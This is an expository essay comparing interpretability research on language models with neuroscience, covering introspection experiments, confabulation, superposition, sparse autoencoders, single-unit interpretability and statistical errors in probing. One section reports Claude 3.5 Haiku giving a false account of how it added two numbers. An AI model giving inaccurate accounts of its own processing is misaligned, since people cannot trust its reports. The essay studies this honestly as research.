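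The fairest way to compare people and machines is to give them the same questions. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday stories with a blank to fill in. In one story, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", but both people and models tended to get it wrong. People were right 71% of the time overall, but details that should make no difference affected their answers. When the story had coffee on the table, 79% of people answered correctly, compared with fewer than 1% when it had stew.

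Gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers best matched people's, tended to do badly on the same types of question as they did (a correlation of 0.89). DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored higher than people, with 90% and 87%, but resembled them less. Inattention can't explain all the human errors, because a second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again. Some of these errors may be reasonable, though, such as supposing that the stew is going on the stove because the story mentions a stove.

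If only a model failed like this, critics would say it was merely matching patterns. People fail in the same way, and their behaviour fits both pattern matching and an abstract understanding that they sometimes fail to apply. Studdiford and Lupyan therefore sorted the models' attention heads into those that responded to a story's structure and those that responded to its incidental content. Switching off the content heads made the models' answers much less like people's. Switching off the structure heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

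That is good evidence about the models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people's everyday reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching, but their evidence for this is weaker because they did not switch off anything in the 142 people. Their conclusion assumes that similar errors have similar causes, and the addition example shows how that assumption can be wrong.

### How well people explain themselves

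Psychologists have had discouraging results from asking people how they got their answers, so asking a system the same question may not be the shortcut it appears to be.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and virtually all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their behaviour, so they infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, and sincerely report that. As evidence, they noted that people's explanations tended to match the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described.

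Psychologists call this confabulation. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a detail that only the rejected face had. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

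Verbal reports can still be useful evidence. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that reports are reliable when people say what they are thinking during a task or immediately afterwards, report only what they were already attending to, and don't have to explain why they did something. For example, someone multiplying 24 by 36 aloud can reliably report the intermediate products. The shoppers were in a much worse position because the researchers asked them for a cause, which they had probably never attended to.

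### Asking Claude how it adds

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation was false. The researchers traced the computation on this longer prompt too, and found the same combination of a rough estimate and an exact last digit as before.

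The model's explanation is also the one an onlooker would have given, as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. Training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right, while its explanations imitate those in its training text, written mostly by people who added by carrying. Asking the model how it did the sum also broke Ericsson and Simon's rules, because the request came after the fact and the steps had taken place inside the network without ever appearing in the text. A model that writes out its working can at least refer back to it.

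A model that gives one false report about its own processing may still be able to give accurate ones. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey, from the same team, published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a series of experiments that tested Claude's reports about its own activations. To get a direction in activation space for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's activations on a request to talk about bread and subtracted its average activations on requests about other words. The prompt told Claude that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. On some trials Lindsey added the direction for a word to the model's activations, so the correct answer was known in advance.

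Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, noticed and correctly named the concept on about 20% of trials, at the best layer and injection strength. Without an injection, the production models never claimed to notice one in 100 trials. To count as introspection, Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes. The model also must not have inferred the state from its own earlier words, and must have registered the state in some way before putting it into words. The experiments address the last requirement only indirectly. (Whether a state that a system can report is thereby conscious is a separate question.)

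The controls address some simpler explanations. Injections did not make Claude say yes to unrelated questions where the answer should be no. The injection might still have only made Claude more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought was a way to do so. Lindsey therefore tried a version in which Claude could talk about any concept if it noticed nothing, and it still succeeded 18% of the time. Success depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection.

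### Noticing that something is wrong

Researchers soon repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 different concepts into two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected an injection on 54% of coherent trials at the best layer, but it did not name the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Its wrong answer was "apple" in three cases out of four. If the model had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept. They found no such relationship, and conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal comes with an invented explanation.

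Their controls were less reassuring than Anthropic's. In one setting, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to notice injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either of these statements, so the effect seems to go beyond a general tendency to say yes, at least at some layers.

In Lindsey's design, a model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone has altered its activations, so a correct report doesn't show which of the two the model detected. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no injection. Four open models frequently classified these as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two kinds of trial apart. Singh and colleagues point out that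 a simple rule could do the same job without introspection, by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some threshold.

Singh and colleagues also found a case much like Clever Hans, in which a model that seemed to be consulting its own activations was getting the answers from the sentences it was shown. In an earlier experiment, other researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label more. The model did well, but Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier with access only to the words could predict the labels just as well. When they changed the labels so that the meaning of the sentences no longer revealed them, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

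Whether detecting an anomaly counts as introspection depends partly on what the model does next. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) allows that detection can be the first stage of introspection, provided the model then represents its own state and bases its answer on that, rather than turning the disturbance directly into words. Telling which of these happens requires examining the mechanism. Macar, Yang and colleagues have begun to do this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, and report that the ability comes largely from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

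### What a checked report is worth

Once researchers can check a model's reports against its internals, they can treat the reports like readings from an instrument with a known error rate. Suppose they inject a concept on half of all trials, and the model reports 20% of the injections. If it gives no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Even at that rate, a report of an injection would be right 87% of the time (0.10 out of 0.115). The absence of a report is much less informative, because it lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 45%.

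These figures hold only for trials like the ones that produced them. Singh and colleagues' misleading prompts would add many false alarms, making a report of an injection much weaker evidence that one had occurred. So accurate reports on one kind of question give only limited reason to trust reports on another. Claude's reports of injected concepts don't show whether it can describe how it adds, and the one report of its addition that anyone checked was wrong.

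The same caution applies within a single answer. When Lindsey injected a direction derived from text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly said that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It added that the thought was "overly intense" and stood out unnaturally. The experiment confirms the injection and its subject, but the rest of the answer may be embellishment.

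## Evidence from recording single units

A researcher who doubts a system's reports about itself can look inside it instead. The simplest way is to record from a single unit while the system receives many inputs, and note which ones make the unit respond. Neuroscientists have done this with electrodes for about a century, and interpretability researchers can do it for every unit in a network. Early results in both fields encouraged the idea that each unit represents one thing, but both fields later moved away from it. In late 2026, several interpretability researchers argued that their field had moved away from the idea for bad reasons.

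### From single neurons to populations

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of cats. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* retells how they tried one stimulus after another for hours with little effect. Then the edge of a glass slide moving in the projector swept a shadow across the cat's view, and the neuron they were recording fired rapidly. Neurons in this area respond to edges at particular angles, a discovery that helped the pair win a Nobel Prize in 1981. The neuron had seemed unresponsive because they had been showing it the wrong things, and recording can never rule out a response to a stimulus nobody has presented.

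Other researchers found neurons in monkeys that responded to faces. In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed a neuron doctrine for perception, which held that what we perceive corresponds to the activity of a small number of highly selective neurons, each representing something about as complex as what a single word names. The caricature of this view is the grandmother cell, a neuron that fires only for your grandmother. If memory worked like that, the death of one neuron could erase your memory of her, and the brain would need a spare neuron for everything it might ever have to recognise.

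In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues found a neuron that looked rather like a grandmother cell. They were recording from epilepsy patients whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The neuron responded to several different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other people, animals or buildings. It later also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

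Such a neuron need not be a grandmother cell. Suppose each neuron responds to 100 of the 20,000 things a patient can recognise, and the experimenters show pictures of 100 of the 20,000. About 61% of neurons will respond to none of the pictures, 30% to exactly one and 9% to two or more. So more than three quarters of the neurons that respond to any picture will seem to respond to only one thing, although each also responds to 99 things that the experimenters didn't show. And if the brain had only one Aniston neuron, a few dozen electrodes would have been very unlikely to find it.

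Some information is clearly not in single neurons at all. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues studied neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys reaching in different directions. Each neuron fired most for one preferred direction and gradually less as the movement turned away from it. One neuron's firing rate is therefore ambiguous, because directions on either side of the preferred one produce the same rate. The researchers combined the neurons as follows:

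P = Σ (rᵢ − r̄ᵢ) cᵢ

Here cᵢ is an arrow in neuron i's preferred direction, rᵢ is the neuron's firing rate during the movement, and r̄ᵢ is its average rate. The sum P pointed close to the direction of the monkey's reach. This is a population code, in which many neurons jointly carry the information.

Mixed selectivity, in which a neuron responds to a combination of features, also departs from Barlow's picture. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. Many neurons responded to combinations, such as a particular picture in a particular position during one version of the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when the researchers excluded the neurons selective for a single aspect of the task, they could still decode that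 aspect from the rest.

Neurons like these look untidy, but they make some computations much easier. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and suppose a later neuron should respond only when they differ. No weighted sum of a and b, followed by a threshold, can do this. If a third neuron fires only when both are 1, the later neuron can compute:

a + b − 2ab

This gives 0 when the two are equal and 1 when they differ. Rigotti and colleagues also found that the variety of combinations in the neural activity shrank on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the monkeys relied on that variety.

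### Superposition

Research on vision networks followed a similar course. Researchers found units that detected recognisable objects, and manipulating some of these units changed the network's output. But Hu and colleagues note that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance to the task. Some units, which interpretability researchers call polysemantic, also seemed to have several unrelated meanings. One unit in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one unit responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

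The leading explanation was superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show how it could work. The essential idea fits in two dimensions. Take two units and three features, and give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The two units hold the sum of the vectors of whichever features are active. To read a feature, take the dot product of that sum with the feature's own vector and replace negative values with zero. Each vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with either of the others, so the readings are:

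| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout recovers a single active feature exactly because it removes the negative interference with the other two. When two features are active, each loses half its value, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

Whether superposition reduces error depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, the squared error summed over the three features averages about 0.00015. A network that represented features 1 and 2 with one unit each and left out feature 3 would have an average error of 0.01, more than sixty times as much. If each feature is active half the time, superposition does worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.5. The hypothesis therefore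 applies to rare features, and most subjects are rare in ordinary text.

A researcher recording from the first of these two units would see it respond to all three features, positively to one and negatively to the others. However, a unit can be polysemantic without superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas. Suppose there are only two features, with directions at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the axes. Both units respond to both features, but the features don't interfere. The network has enough dimensions for both features, and their directions don't line up with the individual units the researcher recorded.

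The older term "distributed representation" also covers both composition and superposition, which a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread distinguishes. A composed representation of a red square might combine a feature for red with a feature for square, both of which are relevant to the input. In superposition, the overlap between features is just an unwanted side effect of saving space. Mixed selectivity in the monkeys differs from both, because their neurons' responses to combinations were useful in themselves.

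### Sparse codes in brains and networks

If features are rare and their directions overlap, one way to recover them is to look for the shortest list of directions that adds up to the activity. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had used this approach in 1996 to explain Hubel and Wiesel's neurons. They trained a program to rebuild small patches of natural photographs as sums of learned patterns, with a penalty for using many patterns at once. A sparse autoencoder does nearly the same with a network's activations. The two quantities to minimise are:

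Sparse coding: ‖I − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

Sparse autoencoder: ‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

In the first line, I is a patch of an image, the φ's are the learned patterns, and the a's are the amounts of each pattern. S is a function that penalizes nonzero amounts, and λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to accuracy. In the second line, x is a vector of activations, the d's are the feature directions, and the f's are how strongly each feature is active, which can't be negative. Olshausen and Field's program learned small edges at various angles, much like the edges that drive neurons in a cat's visual cortex. The cat's neurons may therefore respond to edges because natural scenes can be described using only a few of them at a time.

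The methods differ in how they find the amounts. Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best combination for each new image, whereas an autoencoder calculates each f in one pass:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The e's and c's are further weights that it learns in training. The shortcut takes much less computing but is somewhat less accurate. In the example with three features, a search that penalises long lists recovers features 1 and 2 almost perfectly when both are active. No choice of weights lets the one-pass formula correctly recover every feature that is active alone and every pair that is active together.

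*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an early application from 2023, presented sparse autoencoders as a way to avoid the problem of polysemantic units. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) treats superposition as a problem that neuroscience and AI share. Some neuroscientists now use sparse methods on brain recordings.

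An autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, and researchers soon found that the missing part can matter a lot. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model made its predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit would require inserting several autoencoders at once.

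The features can also be unreliable. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into many narrower ones. In a related failure called absorption, a feature for words beginning with "s" may stay inactive on "short" because a feature for that word already covers it. Hu and colleagues add that there is no unique set of features to find. Two autoencoders trained separately on the same activations can produce different features, though the overall regions of activation space that the features cover are more stable.

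A plausible label can also conceal what a feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features, from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, that both seemed to represent green. Both were active when researchers asked the model the colour of grass, but only one affected the answer, which changed to "Red" when they suppressed that feature. The other turned out to concern the codes programmers use for colours. Suppressing it changed the model's answer about green's code from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to pick the influential feature in each of ten groups of similar candidates. It did little better than chance when it saw only the texts that most activated each candidate. Researchers usually label single units from the same kind of evidence.

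In practice, autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, according to *Methodological disaster zone*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that autoencoders can even produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

Features could still be directions despite this evidence, since a poor method can fail to find something real. But the evidence weakened the case for giving up on single units, because that case had depended partly on having something better to replace them.

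### The return to single units

The earlier comparisons had also been biased against single units, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. An MLP layer multiplies its units' activations by a table of weights before adding the results to the residual stream. Previous researchers had mostly compared autoencoder features with these results, each of which mixes contributions from many units. Arora and colleagues used the activations from before the multiplication. The layer adjusts each of those activations separately, which is a reason to expect the network's features to line up with them.

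Their test was grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They selected a small circuit, fixed every part outside it at its average activation, and measured how much of the preference survived:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the size of the model's preference for the correct verb, and "nothing" means every part is fixed at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. Switching to the units' own activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better method for choosing units, about 200 units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which made them as efficient as autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues also found small groups of units responsible for the step from a city to its state in a version of the Dallas problem.

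This is good evidence that units are efficient parts for building circuits. It does not show what each unit does in other contexts, because the agreement sentences all followed a few simple templates.

In October 2026 *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further. Cammarata had helped write *Zoom In*, which introduced the best-known example of superposition, the car feature that InceptionV1 spreads over several dog units. The original interpretation was that the network stored the car there for later units to recover. Cammarata now says that no later unit reads that combination, and that the network was therefore not storing anything. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure that such storage would require.

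Cammarata also disputes that the deeper layers of InceptionV1 were hard to interpret because they had too few units. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, 99–100% of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of units caused superposition, units in the smallest versions should have responded to unrelated things. Instead, small networks had a unit for cars in general, and larger networks had separate units for different kinds of car. This is the strongest part of his case, because the results could have matched what the superposition hypothesis predicts, but it depends on his judgement of what is easy to interpret.

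He attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a unit develops new roles from its earlier ones during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the unit only after training might well call its meanings unrelated.

In Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, an artificial unit can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. From preliminary audits, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the other 2–4%. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of units interpretable.

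### What the November tests found

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out the next month and studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many small MLP layers, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most units had one kind of role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

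They also had AI agents write a description of each unit, then tested whether another model could use it to tell passages that activated the unit from random text. The model was right 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, because a description only has to separate passages about, say, Colorado from passages about anything else. In a harder test, they switched a unit off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that perfect predictions could have repaired. The researchers also used the descriptions to write texts that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

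A unit in an MLP layer always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied units by what that vector contributes. One unit in Llama 3.1 responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about a Gospel, so it seems polysemantic when judged by its inputs. But its output has a single effect: it makes the model more likely to produce "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

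Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also tested whether units are useful. They found that units detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, units worked about as well as trained methods.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are hard to compare

The two figures come from different models, but much of the gap between them may come from different definitions of success. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of 307,000 units in GPT-2. For 5,203 of those units (1.7%), the explanation accounted for more than half of the variance in the unit's activations. Cammarata's estimate counts poles with one main function, and he says the result depends on how far into the weak activations one looks.

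For example, suppose a unit's activation is 5 on text about Colorado, which makes up 1% of tokens, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on everything else. Someone who audited only its strong activations would conclude that it has a single function, because they all occur on text about Colorado. Yet the explanation "Colorado" accounts for only about 45% of the variance, because the weak activations are so common, and the unit fails the 2023 test. If its activation on Colorado were 10, the same explanation would account for 78%, and the unit would pass.

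Concentrating on strong activations is reasonable if the model makes little use of weak ones, and the companion paper's result on switching off the weak ones supports that. Other choices make it easier for a unit to count as clean. A unit that responds positively to one subject and negatively to an unrelated one has two meanings, but it is counted as having two clean poles. Judges could also invent a connection between two unrelated jobs, so it would help to know how often the same judges would connect jobs taken at random from two different units.

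The choice of texts also matters. A unit may seem to have one meaning because the sample contained only one of the things it responds to, which is also the problem with the Aniston neuron. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for results on gibberish, on new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around its safety training.

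inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the companion paper's test on 23 open models, measuring how many units each needs per token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of those units had a clear meaning, nobody could read an explanation of one token that mentioned them all. The figure for Goodfire's own model also depends on what one counts. It keeps 7.8% of the units in the chosen experts, but about 18% once the count includes an extra expert that processes every token.

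The same tests showed that a router can make units look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only certain kinds of token and its units have fewer kinds to respond to. In two other mixture-of-experts models, this sorting accounted for much of the units' apparent selectivity. inneratom-ai had not yet checked for this effect in Goodfire's model or tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main function.

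### Superposition in one part of a network

In August 2026, two months before Cammarata's essay, Anthropic's team was still treating superposition and polysemantic units as its starting point. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, examined a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. With so few dimensions, the directions for different tokens have to overlap. The researchers calculated the resulting direct connections between tokens. The largest connection from "IN" raised the score of "utions", but "utions" never followed "IN" in the training text, so the connection could only make predictions worse. Removing the least effective 70% of all such connections did very little harm.

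These results show interference in the residual stream of a trained transformer. But the researchers assumed that the MLP units were polysemantic and replaced them with learned features, so they did not test the claim that Cammarata denies.

Both sides may therefore be right about different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP units. Superposition in both places would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits look much smaller in the units' own activations than in the layer's output to the residual stream.

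### The unit of analysis as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against the alternatives. Researchers who find a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the population carries the same information, and those who find a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons would be enough to explain the behaviour.

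Neuroscientists have already had to do this. Hubel and Wiesel's edge detectors and Georgopoulos's population code are both real, and come from different brain areas performing different tasks. The 2026 results give neuroscientists a reason to ask how much of a neuron's apparent untidiness comes from the choice of stimuli or from ignoring what its output does. Rigotti's neurons pass that check better than most, since their responses to combinations had an identifiable use. The results are not a reason to return to Barlow's doctrine, because the way a transformer applies its adjustment to each MLP unit has no exact counterpart in the brain.

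How well single units explain a network may depend on the network as well as on the part studied. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that units in AlexNet, an influential vision network from 2012, were a worse basis for explanation than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. If Cammarata is right that architecture explains the results in InceptionV1, units could be the better basis in newer networks.

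The dispute may also matter less to some laboratories than it once did. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-term programme of decomposing whole models into interpretable components and towards work with nearer-term uses in safety. For those uses, a researcher can compare units and learned features on the same task and choose whichever predicts or changes the relevant behaviour with the fewest parts.

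## Evidence from decoding, and the statistical errors it invites

Researchers can sometimes read a property from a thousand units together even if no single unit responds to it. To find such properties, they train a simple classifier on recorded brain activity or a network's activations and check how often it is right. Neuroscientists call this decoding, and interpretability researchers usually call it probing. It takes little effort and works on almost any system, but it can easily produce false findings. Brain-imaging researchers learned this through about fifteen years of embarrassing demonstrations, most of which now have a counterpart in interpretability.

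### How decoding works

Suppose a neuroscientist wants to know whether activity in one region of the brain distinguishes animals from tools. A functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which roughly follow the activity of nearby neurons. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and takes a new picture of them all every two or three seconds. The procedure has four steps:

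1. Record. A volunteer looks at a few hundred pictures, and for each one the scanner measures the activity of, say, 200 voxels in the region.
2. Label. The neuroscientist marks each set of 200 numbers "animal" or "tool", according to what was on the screen.
3. Fit. A program uses some of the labelled sets to choose weights that make the score w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀₀x₂₀₀ + b positive for animals and negative for tools as often as possible.
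4. Test. The neuroscientist calculates the score for pictures that played no part in the fitting, and counts how often its sign is right. Guessing would give 50%.

With a language model, sentences replace the pictures and one layer's activations replace the voxels. To find out which layers hold information about whether a film review is favourable, a researcher can run several hundred reviews through the model, average each layer's activations over the tokens of each review, and fit a separate classifier for each layer.

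The held-out cases matter because a good fit to the training data proves nothing by itself. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) point out in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that a classifier with 100 weights can perfectly separate 100 recordings even if there is no real difference between the two groups. A layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of activations, so a classifier trained on them can have the same problem even with a few hundred sentences.

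The classifier also has to be simple. The activity of a person's retina contains everything they can see of a cat, and a large enough classifier could extract "cat" from it, but the classifier would be doing most of the visual processing itself. A weighted sum can compute much less, so if it succeeds, the information was already in an easily readable form.

Even a weighted sum can memorise. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. Suppose a probe reads parts of speech from a model's activations. The researchers assign every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" is always a 7 and "run" is always a 2. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences must have memorised which word has which label. A probe that scores 97% on real parts of speech and 95% on random labels is weak evidence about the model.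 If it scores 97% and 60%, more of its accuracy on parts of speech is due to the activations.

### Information that is present but unused

A probe that passes this check still shows only that the information is available. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study of human vision in which Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues decoded an object's category from activity across much of the visual system. They then tested whether the same classifiers predicted people's behavior when sorting the objects. If people rely on a region's activity, pictures that the region's classifier scores far from zero should be easier to sort. This was true of only some of the regions that held the information.

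In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found a similar gap in language networks. Their probes could detect grammatical properties that the networks did not need for the task they were trained on. Words carry a lot of information, and nothing in training specifically removes what a network doesn't use. In the same year, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a network's activations and measured the effect on its behaviour. They found that a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the network depended on a property.

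A failed probe is also ambiguous, because a network could use information that no weighted sum can read, such as whether two inputs differ, as in the earlier example of mixed selectivity.

### A thousand tests and a dead salmon

Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. This standard is reasonable for one test, but analyzing a brain scan involves thousands. If someone runs 1,000 independent tests on noise, about 50 (1,000 × 0.05) will be significant.

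False positives remain a problem even when some of the effects are real. Suppose 100 of 1,000 units respond to some property, and tests at the 5% significance level detect 80 of them. The other 900 units will produce about 45 false positives, so more than a third of the roughly 125 positive results will be wrong.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead salmon to make this point. They showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must be feeling. They then compared the signal in 8,064 voxels between the photographs and rest. The difference was significant in 16 voxels, several of them clustered inside the salmon's brain cavity.

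The researchers required at least three adjacent voxels to pass p < 0.001, a standard threshold in brain imaging and much stricter than 0.05. Many people in the field trusted rules like this, but noise in neighbouring voxels is often similar, partly because standard processing blurs the image, so false positives tend to form clusters too.

There are two common ways to correct for the number of tests. One limits the chance of any false positive. Its simplest version divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for 1,000 tests a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00005. The other limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results, and misses fewer real effects. Bennett and colleagues tried a method of each type, and no voxel in the salmon was significant under either, even when they relaxed the threshold to 0.25.

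Meloux and colleagues repeated the demonstration on BERT, a language network from 2018. They replaced all its weights with random numbers and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. For each layer, they found the main directions along which the activations varied and tested whether each one correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Without correction, some of the correlations were significant, even though the network had never been trained.

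Studies of language models can involve many more tests. The stand-in that Anthropic's researchers used to trace the Dallas sentence had 30 million features. If someone searched that many features for a property that none of them represented, about 30,000 would still pass the salmon study's threshold by chance.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

In the 2000s, many fMRI studies reported astonishingly strong links between brain activity and personality. One study of 13 people, for example, found a correlation of 0.88 between activity in one region and how distressed they felt when other players excluded them from a game. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, realised that such numbers were too good to be true. Noise in two measurements limits how strongly they can correlate:

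observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability here means how closely repeated measurements agree. Vul and colleagues put it at about 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI. Even if the true correlation were perfect, researchers should therefore observe no more than about 0.75 on average.

Vul and colleagues asked how the correlations in 55 articles had been calculated, and received replies for 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had correlated every voxel with a personality score, kept the voxels with the highest correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data. Vul and colleagues showed that this method produces very high correlations from pure noise. They illustrated the error by searching ten days of prices for 3,315 stocks and finding a set that had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an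 Alaskan island.

Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. With 13 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.80 to be significant at 0.001. If the true correlation is 0.5, a study this small will either miss it or greatly exaggerate it. Choosing voxels with one half of the data and estimating their correlations with the other half corrects the exaggeration, but reducing the number of misses requires more participants.

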